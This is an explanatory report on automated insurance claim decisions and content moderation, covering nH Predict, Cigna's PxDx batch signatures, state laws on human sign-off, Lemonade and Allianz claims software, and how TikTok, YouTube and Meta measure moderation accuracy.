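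Many accounts give nH Predict a "90% error rate", a figure that comes from the complaint. According to Zachary (2026), *Your Denial Doesn't Have to Be Correct*, the plaintiffs allege that more than 90% of refusals were reversed when patients appealed. This figure doesn't measure the share of all refusals that were wrong, because patients with a strong case are more likely to appeal. If the allegation is true, the medical directors still signed off on a great many wrong refusals among the cases that were appealed.

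No court has yet ruled on whether nH Predict replaced doctors. Under the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them represent all affected members, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. One measure of damages they propose is the extra premium members paid for a review process they didn't get. In August 2026 the company asked to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a regulator has approved. The plaintiffs argue that the request came too late (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion*, 2026).

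Even if UnitedHealth's account is accurate, nH Predict can affect who loses coverage. A coordinator who sees an estimate of 16 days will probably schedule a review around then, and coverage can end at that review. If the estimate is too short, the medical director may still decide correctly, but the early review creates an extra chance of a wrong refusal. A rule about who signs refusals doesn't cover software that influences when reviews happen.

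### PxDx and the batch signature

Cigna's PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") system is the clearest example of a required signature becoming a formality. It handles claims for care that patients have already received. Software compares each claim with Cigna's list of tests and procedures and the diagnoses that justify each one. Cigna says the system automatically approves claims with a matching diagnosis code and sends mismatches to a medical director for sign-off.

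In March 2023, the news organization ProPublica and its partner The Capitol Forum reported what that sign-off involved. Former Cigna employees said that medical directors signed refusals in batches without seeing patient records. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. Internal documents showed that over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

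Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It says PxDx speeds up payment for routine tests and never stops anyone from receiving care, because the review happens afterwards. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which gives both sides' positions in a lawsuit over the system, Cigna says the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate. It also says medical directors look at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and "other basic information submitted with the claim" before they approve a refusal.

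Cigna describes its doctors as checking the procedure, the code and the policy, which the software has already compared. A doctor who checks them again might notice a fault in the list. But the more likely error is that a patient needed a test for a reason the code doesn't show, and the doctor can't find that error without the medical record. Even if Cigna's doctors took much longer than 1.2 seconds per claim, they would catch only slightly more errors.

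Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had bone pain, and his doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency. A $350 blood test confirmed it, but Cigna refused to pay. On his first appeal, another Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because he had no previously documented deficiency, although a deficiency is hard to document without a test. An outside reviewer then read his record and decided, seven months after the test, that it had been justified. Cigna paid.

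The cost of review matters as much as the missed errors. Former executives told ProPublica that a refusal costs a few hundred dollars to process when a nurse screens the claim and a medical director reviews it. The tests on the PxDx list typically cost about the same, so under proper review Cigna often did better to pay. In 2014 it considered adding a test for nerve damage, which it had been paying for without review. It expected to refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal. At even $200 per claim, proper reviews would have cost about $3.6 million, more than the saving. With batch signatures, the refusals saved money, and Cigna added the test to the list.

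Genuine sign-off protects patients because the clinician may catch a wrong refusal, and because having to pay for the clinician's time discourages the insurer from refusing small claims. When a doctor signs refusals in batches, the letters still carry the doctor's name, but patients lose both protections.

This doesn't show that most PxDx refusals were wrong. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the system, said it targeted unneeded or even harmful care and identified claims Cigna had a right to refuse. Nobody outside the company knows how many patients had a good reason for a test that the list didn't recognize.

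In March 2025 a federal judge in California narrowed the lawsuit by dismissing the patients' claim for the unpaid benefits. According to Cigna's summary of the ruling, the patients couldn't point to anything in their plans that required coverage or prohibited a system like PxDx. The judge let some of them continue with claims that Cigna had failed in its duty to act in members' interests and had broken California's unfair competition law. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) links that decision to Cigna's own requirement that a human doctor evaluate the need for care.

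By August 2026, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), the two sides proposed deadlines of 29 October for the patients to ask to represent a wider class and 11 January 2027 for Cigna to respond. A parallel case is under way in Connecticut. Neither court has decided whether batch signing met Cigna's obligations.

### Refusal without any review

The third dispute did not depend on sophisticated software. UMR, part of UnitedHealth Group, is the largest US processor of medical claims for employers' health plans. The US Department of Labor (2023) sued it for routinely refusing claims for emergency care and urine drug tests, harming members of at least 2,136 plans.

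According to the complaint, as reported by Healthcare Dive, UMR refused every urine drug test claim from 2015 to 2018 without checking whether the test was medically necessary. It also allegedly used lists of diagnoses to decide emergency care claims, although federal law requires insurers to consider whether an ordinary person with the patient's symptoms would have thought it an emergency. UMR changed its drug test policy, according to the complaint, only after it found that 98% of the refusals of claims from emergency rooms were overturned on appeal. If so, appeals exposed the fault, but only after about three years.

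UMR agreed in February 2025 to pay at least $20.25 million. Under the terms reported in Bloomberg Law's *UnitedHealth Unit Settles With Labor Department for $20 Million* (2025), UMR will pay $68.85 for each patient with a covered drug test claim, and up to $103.27 more for those with the right documents. It will also review covered emergency claims again and pay a penalty of 10% of the total. The company said the settlement concerned processes "that are no longer in place", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *UnitedHealth paying $20.25M to settle lawsuit alleging improper denial*.

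The department relied on the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), the 1974 federal law on workplace benefits. The *Consent Order and Judgment* (2025) lists the department's legal grounds, which include the duty to act prudently on members' behalf and the rules for handling claims. These rules are much older than today's AI and apply whether a computer program or a clerk with a list refuses the claim.

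### What the state laws require

States have responded with laws that differ in what they require, though they look alike in headlines. Some allow only a licensed professional to refuse treatment, while others only prohibit insurers from using AI as the sole basis for a refusal.

Nebraska's 2025 law bars insurers from using an AI algorithm as the sole basis for refusing, delaying or modifying care for lack of medical necessity, according to the American Medical Association's *State Legislative Activity* (2025). A sole-basis rule like this does not by itself specify who else must take part or how carefully. An insurer could argue that any human step, even a click, means that the software was not the sole basis.

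A licensing rule at least names the person who must decide, and the strongest laws also describe what that person must do. For six states, the published summaries give these requirements:

| Law | Who must make a medical refusal | What else it requires | Decisions it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | Licensed physician or other licensed provider competent in the clinical issue | AI can't be the sole means of refusing, delaying or modifying care | Before, during and after treatment |
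| Illinois | "Clinical peer" | No sole use of an automated process | Refusals based on medical necessity |
| Washington SB 5395 | Licensed physician or licensed health professional | Reviewer considers the provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances | Prior authorization |
| Arizona HB 2175 | Insurer's medical director | Individual review and independent medical judgement, without relying solely on any other source | Claims and prior authorization |
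| Utah SB 319 | Health professional | Independent medical judgement, without relying solely on any other source | Prior authorization |
| Alabama SB 63 | Not clearly reserved | AI-aided decisions reflect the patient's own history, and the insurer certifies this every year | Prior authorization |

California's law has applied since January 2025, Washington's since June 2026 and Alabama's since October 2026. Utah's starts in January 2027.

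Alabama's law is the weakest of the six, and summaries of it disagree. Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026) reports that AI can't make a coverage decision alone. *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026) describes rules about what information the AI must use and how insurers must monitor it, but no ban on decisions by AI alone. On that reading, the law doesn't guarantee that a human makes the decision.

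A rule that only requires a licensed reviewer would not clearly have stopped PxDx, since licensed doctors signed the refusals. The patients suing Cigna relied on a California provision that, they say, required a licensed physician to decide even before SB 1120. Washington's list of what a reviewer must consider would rule out signing a refusal without considering the patient's history, but it applies to prior authorization, and PxDx works on claims after treatment. Arizona's law comes closest to stopping PxDx because it covers claims and requires the medical director to review each refusal individually.

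Another advantage of Arizona's wording is that it isn't limited to AI. Earlier versions of the bill were about AI, but the final law, like Utah's, bars sole reliance on recommendations from "any other source". In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". That denial could become a defence under a law about AI or algorithms, but not under Arizona's or Utah's.

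Texas limits automated systems more than any of the six. Its 2025 law prohibits them from making a refusal "wholly or partly" and allows them only for administrative support and fraud detection. This may discourage insurers from showing a reviewer any automated recommendation to refuse. But the ban could be hard to enforce, because software that sorts requests into easy and doubtful ones has arguably played a part in every refusal that follows.

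Several states now collect data too. Washington requires insurers to report the percentage of their prior authorization refusals that they made with the help of AI. Maryland requires quarterly reports on refusals, including whether AI or another software tool was involved. These reports don't show whether the reviewers catch errors. To judge that, regulators would need to know how long reviewers spend on each case, how often they overrule the software and how often appeals succeed.

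### What the state laws miss

Most Americans insured through an employer are in a self-funded plan, in which the employer pays the claims and hires a company like UMR to process them. ERISA exempts these plans from most state insurance law, and according to KFF, it probably also overrides state rules on AI in claims review. All 2,136 plans in the Labor Department's case were self-funded, so a state law on AI would probably not have helped their members. ERISA does require a "full and fair" review of every claim, but the department has not explained what that means when software reviews the claim.

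Administrative refusals are another gap in the state laws. An insurer that refuses a claim because the plan excludes the treatment makes no judgement about medical necessity, so most of those laws may not apply. Some of these decisions are simple enough for software to make. But because of the gap, insurers also have a reason to describe a refusal as administrative when they can.

A few states have begun to regulate *downcoding*, in which an insurer pays for a cheaper service than the one the doctor billed. Since July 2026, Indiana has barred insurers from using AI alone to downcode a claim without a health professional's review of the patient's record. From 2028, Illinois requires a person to make or review every downcoding decision, except those made under self-insured ERISA plans.

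The federal government may also override some of the state laws. An executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. In 2026 the Trump administration proposed that Congress override "cumbersome" state AI laws while leaving general consumer protection in place. The National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* points out that an executive order can't override a state law by itself. The outcome therefore depends largely on Congress and the courts. Arizona's law is probably among the safest, because it regulates how a medical director works and doesn't mention AI.

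### A federal pilot and an industry pledge

While states add limits, the federal government is extending AI review to traditional Medicare, which has required little prior authorization. In its WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) pilot, planned to begin in January 2026, the government hires technology companies to review requests for selected services in six states. Under the terms announced in 2025, a licensed clinician must still make any decision against coverage, but the companies earn a share of the spending they avert, which gives them a reason to refuse more requests. The American Medical Association has criticized the pilot, and members of both houses of Congress have introduced bills to stop it.

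In 2025, many insurers also pledged that medical professionals would review prior authorization refusals made for clinical reasons. The insurers said they already did this, so the pledge mainly confirms existing practice. It may matter most for self-funded plans that state laws can't cover, but it is voluntary, so a company can drop it. The insurers also promised to give at least 80% of electronic approvals immediately in 2027, if the doctor has sent all the necessary records. That target can't be tested yet, and there is little public evidence of how either the pledge or WISeR has affected refusals.

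The pledge has the same asymmetry as the laws. Insurers will speed up approvals with software and keep clinicians for refusals.

### Why only refusals?

The most obvious reason to require sign-off on refusals but not approvals is that a later approval may not undo the harm of going without treatment. In a 2024 American Medical Association survey, more than 90% of physicians linked refusals to delayed care and poor outcomes for patients, although doctors also have a financial interest in approvals. Requiring sign-off on approvals would make the delays worse, because every patient would have to wait for a clinician. But this argument applies only to prior authorization and care in progress, and California and Arizona also require a clinician in claims review, where the patient has already had the treatment and stands to lose money.

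The insurer's financial interest explains more, since the insurer loses money on wrong approvals, while wrong refusals mostly harm the patient. In self-funded plans, however, the employer pays the claims, so the administrator doesn't directly save money by refusing them. UMR's refusals suggest that an administrator can still be careless with members' claims, perhaps because employers choose administrators partly on cost.

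The best argument for requiring human sign-off before a refusal takes effect is that very few patients appeal. Review only on request, which European rules require for refused borrowers, would therefore leave most refusals unreviewed. The PBS journalist Ali Rogin reported that insurers issued more than 49 million refusals in 2021 and that customers appealed about 0.2% of them, or roughly 100,000. The figures are old, but Cigna's internal estimate of the appeal rate for PxDx was also low, at 5%. With so few appeals, an insurer can refuse many valid claims and later pay only a few of them.

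Professional licensing gives a different kind of reason to require a clinician for refusals. A doctor has usually examined the patient and judged the treatment necessary before the insurer receives the request, so refusing it means overruling that doctor. The requirement ensures that only another clinician can do so. Automatic approvals follow the judgment of a licensed person who has usually already reviewed the case, though not one who works for the insurer.

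However, that person has a financial interest, because doctors and hospitals earn money from the treatments they request. KFF notes that AI tools can help them choose billing codes that command higher rates. If an insurer automatically approves certain combinations of codes, such tools can be aimed at those combinations. Indiana's law addresses this risk by also barring providers from using AI to submit claims unless the provider or a billing professional reviews them.

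Wrong approvals eventually raise members' premiums. They can also injure patients, for example when a plan pays for an unnecessary operation or a drug with no proven benefit. Some studies suggest that prior authorization can cut costs without lowering the quality of care, according to a 2025 report by the commission that advises Congress on Medicaid. Those savings require insurers to refuse some requests, and the more clinician time the law requires, the more expensive refusals become, including justified ones.

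For most approvals, the insurer's own interest and a sample audit are probably enough of a check, because the main loss from a mistake is money. They are a weaker check on approvals of risky operations, because an audit comes too late for the patient and the insurer bears only part of the harm. An insurer can still send those requests to a clinician, but the state laws on refusals don't require it.

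## Home, motor and travel claims paid by software

Insurers that cover homes, cars, pets and trips also automate payments more readily than refusals, though they face less legal pressure to do so than health insurers. Many of their claims are small, and an insurer can cap how much its software pays per claim. If the cap is low enough, the insurer can drop human sign-off on payments even if the software makes a fair number of mistakes.

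### From claim to payment

In December 2016 a customer of Lemonade, an American insurer, reported the theft of a $979 parka. According to Claims Journal (2017), the company's claims bot, AI Jim, took three seconds to compare the claim with the policy, run 18 anti-fraud algorithms, approve the claim and send instructions to the bank.

Other automatic payments follow much the same steps. Software checks that the policy was in force and covers this kind of loss. It then estimates the loss, such as the price of a new coat or a car repair cost judged from photographs, and subtracts the deductible, the part the customer pays. A fraud score measures how closely the claim resembles known frauds. If the score is low and the payment is within the limit for automatic settlement, the software orders the transfer.

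In a survey by state insurance commissioners, 88% of 193 car insurers and 70% of 194 home insurers used or planned to use AI, according to the Florida House of Representatives' *Mandatory Human Reviews of Insurance Claim Denials* (2026), a staff analysis of a bill. In claims handling, the insurers used it to analyse accident images, estimate settlement values and detect fraud. An insurer can do all of this and still have an adjuster, the employee who settles claims, approve every payment.

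Claims typically go to an adjuster if the amount is large, the software flags possible fraud, or the insurer is likely to refuse payment. Injuries and disputed liability are also reasons to involve an adjuster, because the first payment may not be the last. A driver who claims $400 for a bumper may later claim far more for a neck injury, and paying for the bumper could weaken the insurer's position in a dispute over the injury.

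### Lemonade

Lemonade's claims bot, AI Jim, handled roughly 55% of the insurer's claims from start to finish at the end of 2025, according to its annual report (*Form 10-K*). The bot also took the customer's first report of a loss 96% of the time. It passes a claim to an employee if it lacks the authority to settle it or detects a possible problem.

The 55% is a share of the number of claims. The automated share of the money Lemonade pays out is probably lower, because it pays many simple theft and standard pet claims almost instantly, while property damage and liability claims can take longer. In many cases a person still reviews the incident before the company approves the claim.

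Automation has made small claims much cheaper to handle. Lemonade's cost per pet claim fell from $65 to $14 as that business grew. On a $250 vet's bill, $65 would be about a quarter of the payment. Some of the saving comes from software collecting documents and assigning work, rather than from dropping human sign-off.

Lemonade's statements about rejecting claims are harder to reconcile. In May 2021, Twitter users criticised the company for a post that seemed to claim its AI could spot fraud from "non-verbal cues" in customers' videos. Lemonade (2021) replied that it had never let AI reject claims automatically and never would, because AI can be biased against some communities. But in its annual report for 2025, the company says claims are often "paid or declined through our claims bot, AI Jim, within seconds".

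A Lemonade spokeswoman explained the difference in 2021, in a report carried by KTVZ, an Oregon television station. She said AI Jim could reject a claim "based on rules", for instance if the customer had no active policy or the claim was below the deductible, but artificial intelligence would not make that decision. If Lemonade still works this way, both statements can be true.

For the customer, though, a refusal by rule is still a fully automated decision. Even a sound rule gives the wrong answer when the software applies it to a wrong fact, such as the misread invoice date in the kitchen-floor example. Lemonade's 55% figure doesn't separate payments from refusals, so it doesn't show how often this could happen.

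Lemonade says it tries to reduce its incentive to refuse valid claims by giving some leftover money to charities that customers choose. The incentive remains, because the board decides each year whether to give anything, and donations since 2017 total a little over $12 million. The incentive has probably grown. Other insurers carried about 55% of Lemonade's risk until mid-2025 and about 20% in the following year, so the company now keeps more of what it saves by refusing a claim and bears more of the cost of a wrong payment.

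### Project Nemo

Allianz, the German insurance group, launched Project Nemo in Australia in July 2025 to handle claims for food that spoils when a storm cuts the power. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue*, published that November, follows an invented customer, Laura, who loses AUD 250 of food in a 20-hour outage. Seven AI agents handle her claim:

| Agent | Task |
|---|---|
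| Planner | Starts the workflow and receives the results |
| Cyber | Watches over data security |
| Coverage | Checks that the policy covers spoiled food |
| Weather | Confirms that a matching weather event took place |
| Fraud | Looks for signs of fraud |
| Payout | Works out the amount |
| Audit | Reviews the process and summarizes it for a person |

Allianz's Nemo handles claims under AUD 500. Its agents finish in under five minutes, and an employee then decides whether to pay. "By design, payout decisions are never automated," said Maria Janssen, an executive at Allianz Services. Allianz reported that it cut processing and settlement time by 80%, from several days to a day or a few hours. Since the agents need only minutes, most of the remaining wait must come after they finish, when the claim is with the employee or the bank.

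How much protection the employee adds depends on what they look at. The audit agent's summary covers the checks that the other agents made, so an employee who reads only that will have trouble spotting anything the agents missed. Allianz's account gives the time saved but not how often employees catch errors.

By March 2026 the company was describing the human step differently. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* reports that processing time for claims under AUD 500 had dropped from around seven days to less than one, and that "potential rejections are escalated to experienced claims handlers", but it doesn't mention an employee approving every payment. Allianz may have dropped sign-off on payments and kept it for refusals, or it may have described the same process more loosely. Either way, a person still decides likely refusals. The scale of the project is also uncertain, because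 in April 2026 Allianz Australia (2026) called it a pilot with "the potential" to cut times by around 80%.

Allianz has dropped human sign-off on many payments, fully automating 49.7% of its German pet insurance claims in 2025. Software reads the invoice, compares it with the policy and sends the claim to a person if its confidence falls below a threshold. Allianz still counts this as human oversight, which it defines as designated people monitoring an AI system and being able to intervene. This standard is much looser than requiring a person to decide every payout.

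Allianz is also exploring agents for travel delays, simple car claims and property damage. A flight log can confirm a travel delay, much as a weather report can confirm the event behind a food spoilage claim. Complicated car claims have no such outside record, and for those Allianz has so far described a more limited tool. Its Insurance Copilot, launched in Austria in 2024, answers adjusters' questions about a case, according to the company.

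### Why a payment cap makes delegation cheap

Under the cost rule, sign-off saves money if p × d × L exceeds the cost of review, where p is the software's error rate, d is the reviewer's catch rate and L is the loss from an error. An insurer can estimate p and d only by testing, but it can cap L itself. If the software is allowed to pay at most $500, no wrong payment can lose more than that, even if the software misreads a $125.00 invoice as $12,500.

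Dividing the cost of review by p × d gives the payment above which sign-off is worth having. With a $5 review, as in the first section, and a reviewer who never stops a correct payment, the break-even amounts are:

| Error rate | Catch rate | Sign-off pays above |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | $200 |
| 2% | 0.5 | $500 |
| 1% | 0.5 | $1,000 |
| 1% | 0.25 | $2,000 |

An insurer can therefore start with a low cap and raise it as the software improves. The last row accounts for reviewers becoming less careful as they see fewer errors.

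A cap also keeps losses from mistaken payments affordable, which matters because the money is hard to recover. An insurer can in theory ask for it back, but few would pursue a customer over a few hundred dollars of spoiled food.

Caps protect much less against wrong refusals than against wrong payments. A customer wrongly refused AUD 250 loses at most that amount, but the insurer doesn't bear the loss and so has less reason to look for the error. A cap also doesn't protect a customer with a larger claim if the software undervalues the damage and pays a sum below the limit.

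### Many small losses

A cap on each payment does not limit the number of payments. Suppose an insurer receives 20,000 food claims after a cyclone, averaging AUD 250 each. If the software wrongly pays 2% of them at random, the insurer loses AUD 100,000. If the coverage check instead misreads a type of policy held by a fifth of the claimants, all those payments are wrong and the insurer loses AUD 1 million. Nemo is meant to handle surges like this, so a fault could do the most damage when the software is busiest.

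A sample audit would easily find such a fault. Checking one claim in fifty would mean checking 400 claims, and about 80 of them would be wrong. An audit weeks later, though, would come long after the money had gone, so an insurer that pays within hours needs to audit within hours too. Allianz says its dashboards compare AI outputs with actual claim outcomes to detect deviations early. But if nobody re-examines a claim, its outcome is whatever the software decided, so the comparison is informative only if people independently check some of the payments.

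Organized fraudsters exploit the cap by making many claims below it. A group with 200 stolen identities could claim AUD 450 on each and collect AUD 90,000. The underwriters in the car-loan experiment similarly structured risky loans to fall just under a threshold.

Having a person approve every payment again wouldn't help much here, because each claim looks ordinary on its own and the pattern shows only across many claims. Software is better able to find that pattern. Lemonade uses facial recognition on claim videos to flag the same person claiming under different names, and human investigators review the matches. The company also uses software to search for hidden connections between claims.

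Insurers can also limit total automatic payments per day, per customer or per bank account. A daily limit of AUD 200,000 would reduce the loss from any fault, but after a cyclone honest customers would soon use it up, and later claimants would have to wait for an adjuster. A limit per bank account causes fewer such delays, though a well-organized group can get around it by opening more accounts. Spending limits for AI agents have the same weakness if they apply only to single purchases, because an agent can make many purchases that are each under the limit.

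### Rules on refusals

Florida's House Bill 527 would have required human sign-off on refusals for almost every kind of insurance. It passed the state's House by 108 votes to 0 on 5 March 2026 but died in the Senate Rules Committee on 13 March, according to the bill history in the Florida Senate's *Mandatory Human Reviews of Insurance Claim Denials* (2026). Florida's insurance code did not regulate insurers' use of AI when the House considered the bill.

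A Florida House bill would have let AI process claims and recommend refusals, but would have required a "qualified human professional", meaning anyone with legal authority to adjust or deny the claim, to make every decision to refuse a claim or reduce a payment. Claims approved in full would have needed no review. WUSF's *Florida House panel approves insurance AI restriction proposal* (2025) reported that hospitals' and doctors' groups supported the bill and insurers' groups opposed it.

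Unlike many of the state laws on medical refusals, the version that House staff analysed in February 2026 would have required the professional to analyse the claim independently as well as check the software's output. Insurers would also have had to record who made each refusal, on what basis, and the date and time. Those times would have made nominal sign-off fairly easy to detect, since 50 refusals within ten seconds would stand out in the records.

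But the bill required a person to decide every refusal, however simple the reason. If a customer with a $500 deductible claimed $300, an employee would have had to confirm that nothing was due. This would have slowed down a simple calculation, though the employee might also have caught a misread date or amount. For small doubtful claims, insurers might have found it cheaper to pay than to investigate, which would help both honest and dishonest customers.

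A similar bill could return. The House limited a special session in April 2026 to redistricting (Bloomberg Government, *Florida House Only Addressing Redistricting in Special Session*, 2026). But in November the new House speaker, Sam Garrison, urged members to treat the dangers of AI as urgent (Rohrer and Goñi-Lessan, *Affordability, AI on agenda as legislature starts new term*, 2026).

Most other states rely on more general rules. In December 2023 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners adopted a model bulletin on AI, which each state can choose to issue. Twenty-four states had issued it by 2025, according to a law firm's article on Mondaq. The bulletin interprets existing law, under which an insurer's decisions must not be inaccurate, arbitrary or unfairly discriminatory, whatever tools the insurer uses.

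Under the NAIC (2023) bulletin, insurers should have a written programme for their AI systems, with senior managers responsible for it. The programme should cover testing, internal audits, checks on outside suppliers and notice to customers that AI is in use. Regulators can ask to see the programme and details of any system. The bulletin does not require a person to approve a refusal.

Under the bulletin, insurers should match their controls to the risk, based on the possible harm to consumers and how far people are involved in the final decision. The bulletin measures harm by the economic impact on a single consumer, so a fault that wrongly refuses thousands of small claims might look minor. An insurer could also justify lighter controls by pointing to an employee who approves each refusal, even one who barely reads the file, unless the regulator asks how many errors that employee catches.

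## Removing posts and accounts on social platforms

Social platforms let software remove most of the posts that break their rules, and a person usually reviews a removal only if the user appeals. Removing a post is an adverse decision, like refusing health insurance coverage, but many US states require a clinician to sign off on those refusals. TikTok removed about 104 million items in the European Union in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review, according to Social Media Today (2026).

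### From upload to removal

TikTok's software checks the images, audio, titles and descriptions of each upload before other users can see it, according to TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), a filing with the state's attorney general. Posts with no sign of a violation go live. If the software identifies a violation with high confidence, it removes the post, and it sends doubtful posts to a human moderator.

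Moderators also review appeals, videos that reach many views, and user reports of new or complex violations. Much of their work concerns misinformation, hate speech and harassment, where context matters. For example, one person may use a slur as an insult, while another quotes it to complain about it.

Software used to do less of the removal on its own. In the last quarter of 2023, it removed 49% of the items TikTok took down in the EU for breaking its community guidelines. It removed only 12,001 of the 1.9 million items taken down under the youth safety rules. TikTok's 2026 filing gives youth safety as an example of a clear-cut violation that suits automatic removal.

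Part of the rise from 49% to 94.1% comes from a change in counting. TikTok began to include comments in the second half of 2025, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* (2026). TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) reports 27.8 million removals in the EU for the first half of that year, and the total rose to 112 million in the second half. Comments are short and numerous, so software probably handles a larger share of them. For videos alone, the worldwide share was about 87% in the last quarter of 2025, based on figures from the technology news site ITWeb.

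TikTok has also cut its moderators for the EU by 41%, from 6,354 in October 2024 to 3,738. In July 2026 it announced a plan to cut 667 jobs in Ireland, mainly in trust and safety (Dan Israel, *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa*, 2026). The Irish Times' *TikTok starts offering redundancy agreements to staff in Dublin* (2026) put the net loss at about 300 workers, because the company would also create 320 posts. According to the union, the workers at risk included specialists in child abuse and violent extremism, who handle some of the hardest cases. Automation is one cause of the cuts, and another is that the platforms are moving some work to cheaper countries.

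EU law does not stop a platform from making such cuts. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the bloc's main law on online platforms, sets no specific rules on moderation resources and allows automated moderation. Virkkunen (2025) confirmed both points in *Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on behalf of the European Commission*, replying to a question about TikTok from a member of the European Parliament.

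### Why removals don't wait for a person

To have a person approve every removal, TikTok would need many more moderators. Its 104 million removals, divided among 3,738 moderators, come to about 220 per person per working day. At two minutes each, these would fill almost the whole day, and moderators would also have to examine flagged posts that turned out to be harmless. A company of TikTok's size could probably afford the extra staff, so the number of posts only partly explains why it automates some removals.

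Delay is a bigger obstacle. While a moderator reviews a video of someone encouraging self-harm, TikTok can leave it up, which may hurt the users who watch it, or hide it. Hiding it is already a temporary removal, so sign-off only determines whether the removal becomes permanent. A health insurer's delay in refusing a treatment also hurts the patient, but it doesn't put other people at risk.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ran a programme called cross-check that gave posts by politicians, celebrities and other selected accounts extra human review before removal. In December 2022 Meta's Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews the company's moderation decisions, criticized the programme, partly because posts that broke the rules could stay up during the review, which took more than five days on average.

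A mistaken removal is also easier to reverse than a mistaken refusal of treatment. In late 2023, TikTok decided half of uploaders' appeals in under five hours. That delay does little harm to a dance video but may make a post about a demonstration that evening worthless, though the platform bears little of that loss.

### What TikTok's accuracy figure measures

TikTok reported that 97.6% of its automated decisions in the EU in the second half of 2025 were "confirmed as correct", according to Social Media Today (2026). In its report on the last quarter of 2023, TikTok defined accuracy as the share of decisions that it "upheld or maintained", and error as the share it overturned. Under that definition, a wrong removal seems to count as correct if nobody reviews it again.

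The appeals from that quarter support this reading. Uploaders and advertisers made 1,588,819 appeals, and TikTok restored content or access in 945,095 cases, about 59 for every 100 appeals. Yet it reported an error rate of 1.4% for its automated decisions. The appeals also cover decisions by people, and some carry over from one quarter to the next, but neither fact is likely to explain such a large gap. The error rate makes sense if most of the automated decisions drew no appeal.

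Suppose software removes 1,000 posts and 100 of those removals are wrong. If 20 of the 100 affected users appeal and win, the platform can report 98% accuracy when the true figure is 90%. If it then makes the appeal button so hard to find that only five users appeal, reported accuracy rises to 99.5%.

TikTok's error rate also depends on which actions it counts. For September 2023, TikTok reported a rate of about 6%, counting videos and ads reinstated after an appeal as errors. The following quarter, it included restrictions in the calculation, such as keeping a video out of the main recommended feed, and the rate fell to 1.4%. There were nearly five restrictions for every removal that quarter, so the fall doesn't show that the software improved.

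Meta publishes a measure better suited to finding errors nobody appealed. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) defines this measure, enforcement precision, as the percentage of removals that were correct. At the end of the first half of 2026, precision averaged around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Meta and TikTok measure different things, so Meta's lower figures don't mean it makes more mistakes.

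TikTok's software removed about 105 million items in the EU in the second half of 2025. At that volume, an error rate of 2.4% would mean 2.5 million wrong removals, while Facebook's rate of about 9% would mean 9.5 million. Neither company's figure includes harmful posts that the software left up.

### YouTube without its reviewers

YouTube's software normally flagged suspect videos for human reviewers, who assessed them and cleared millions each quarter. When the COVID-19 pandemic sent reviewers home in 2020, YouTube could either limit removals to what the remaining reviewers had time to check or let software remove more videos without human sign-off. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) explains that it chose the second option, knowing that it would remove some videos that broke no rules.

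The table combines YouTube's reinstatement rates with removal totals from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* and appeal counts from the BBC's *YouTube video removals doubled during lockdown*. The last two rows are calculated from the others.

| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 5.6 million | 11.4 million |
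| Appeals | 165,941 | 325,439 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |
| Videos reinstated, approximately | 41,000 | 163,000 |
| Reinstated videos as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% |

Users appealed just under 3% of removals in both quarters, but their appeals succeeded twice as often in the second. If the users who appealed were similar in both quarters, the share of removals that were wrong roughly doubled. Total removals also doubled, so the number of wrong removals would have roughly quadrupled.

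TikTok bases its accuracy rate on overturned decisions. By that method, YouTube's accuracy would have fallen only from 99.3% to 98.6%. The rate hardly changes when errors become much more common, because so few users appeal.

The episode also suggests that appeals are a poor replacement for sign-off. Reviewers had been clearing millions of flagged videos a quarter, while appeals restored about 163,000. The comparison is rough because YouTube probably didn't remove every video its software flagged.

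Besides losing reviewers, YouTube widened the set of videos it removed. For violent extremism and child safety, it accepted lower accuracy and more than tripled removals. A platform that lost its reviewers and kept a strict confidence threshold would probably have removed fewer videos by mistake, but it would have left more harmful ones up.

YouTube reduced the harm its mistakes did to users. It added staff to handle appeals, which could restore wrongly removed videos. Strikes can lead to the loss of a channel, so it also stopped issuing them for videos removed without human review, unless it was very confident that a video broke the rules.

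### What Meta leaves to people

Meta reduced its use of automation and then expanded it again. In January 2025 it stopped using automated systems to look for every kind of violation and focused them on serious ones such as terrorism, child exploitation and fraud. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said the broader scanning had led to "too many mistakes", according to EMARKETER's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* (2025).

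By August 2025, Meta had cut enforcement mistakes in the US by more than 75%, according to its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). Part of the drop came from removing fewer posts, which reduces wrongful removals even if the software is no better. Meta took down 3.4 million posts for hateful conduct in the first quarter of 2025, compared with 7.4 million a year earlier.

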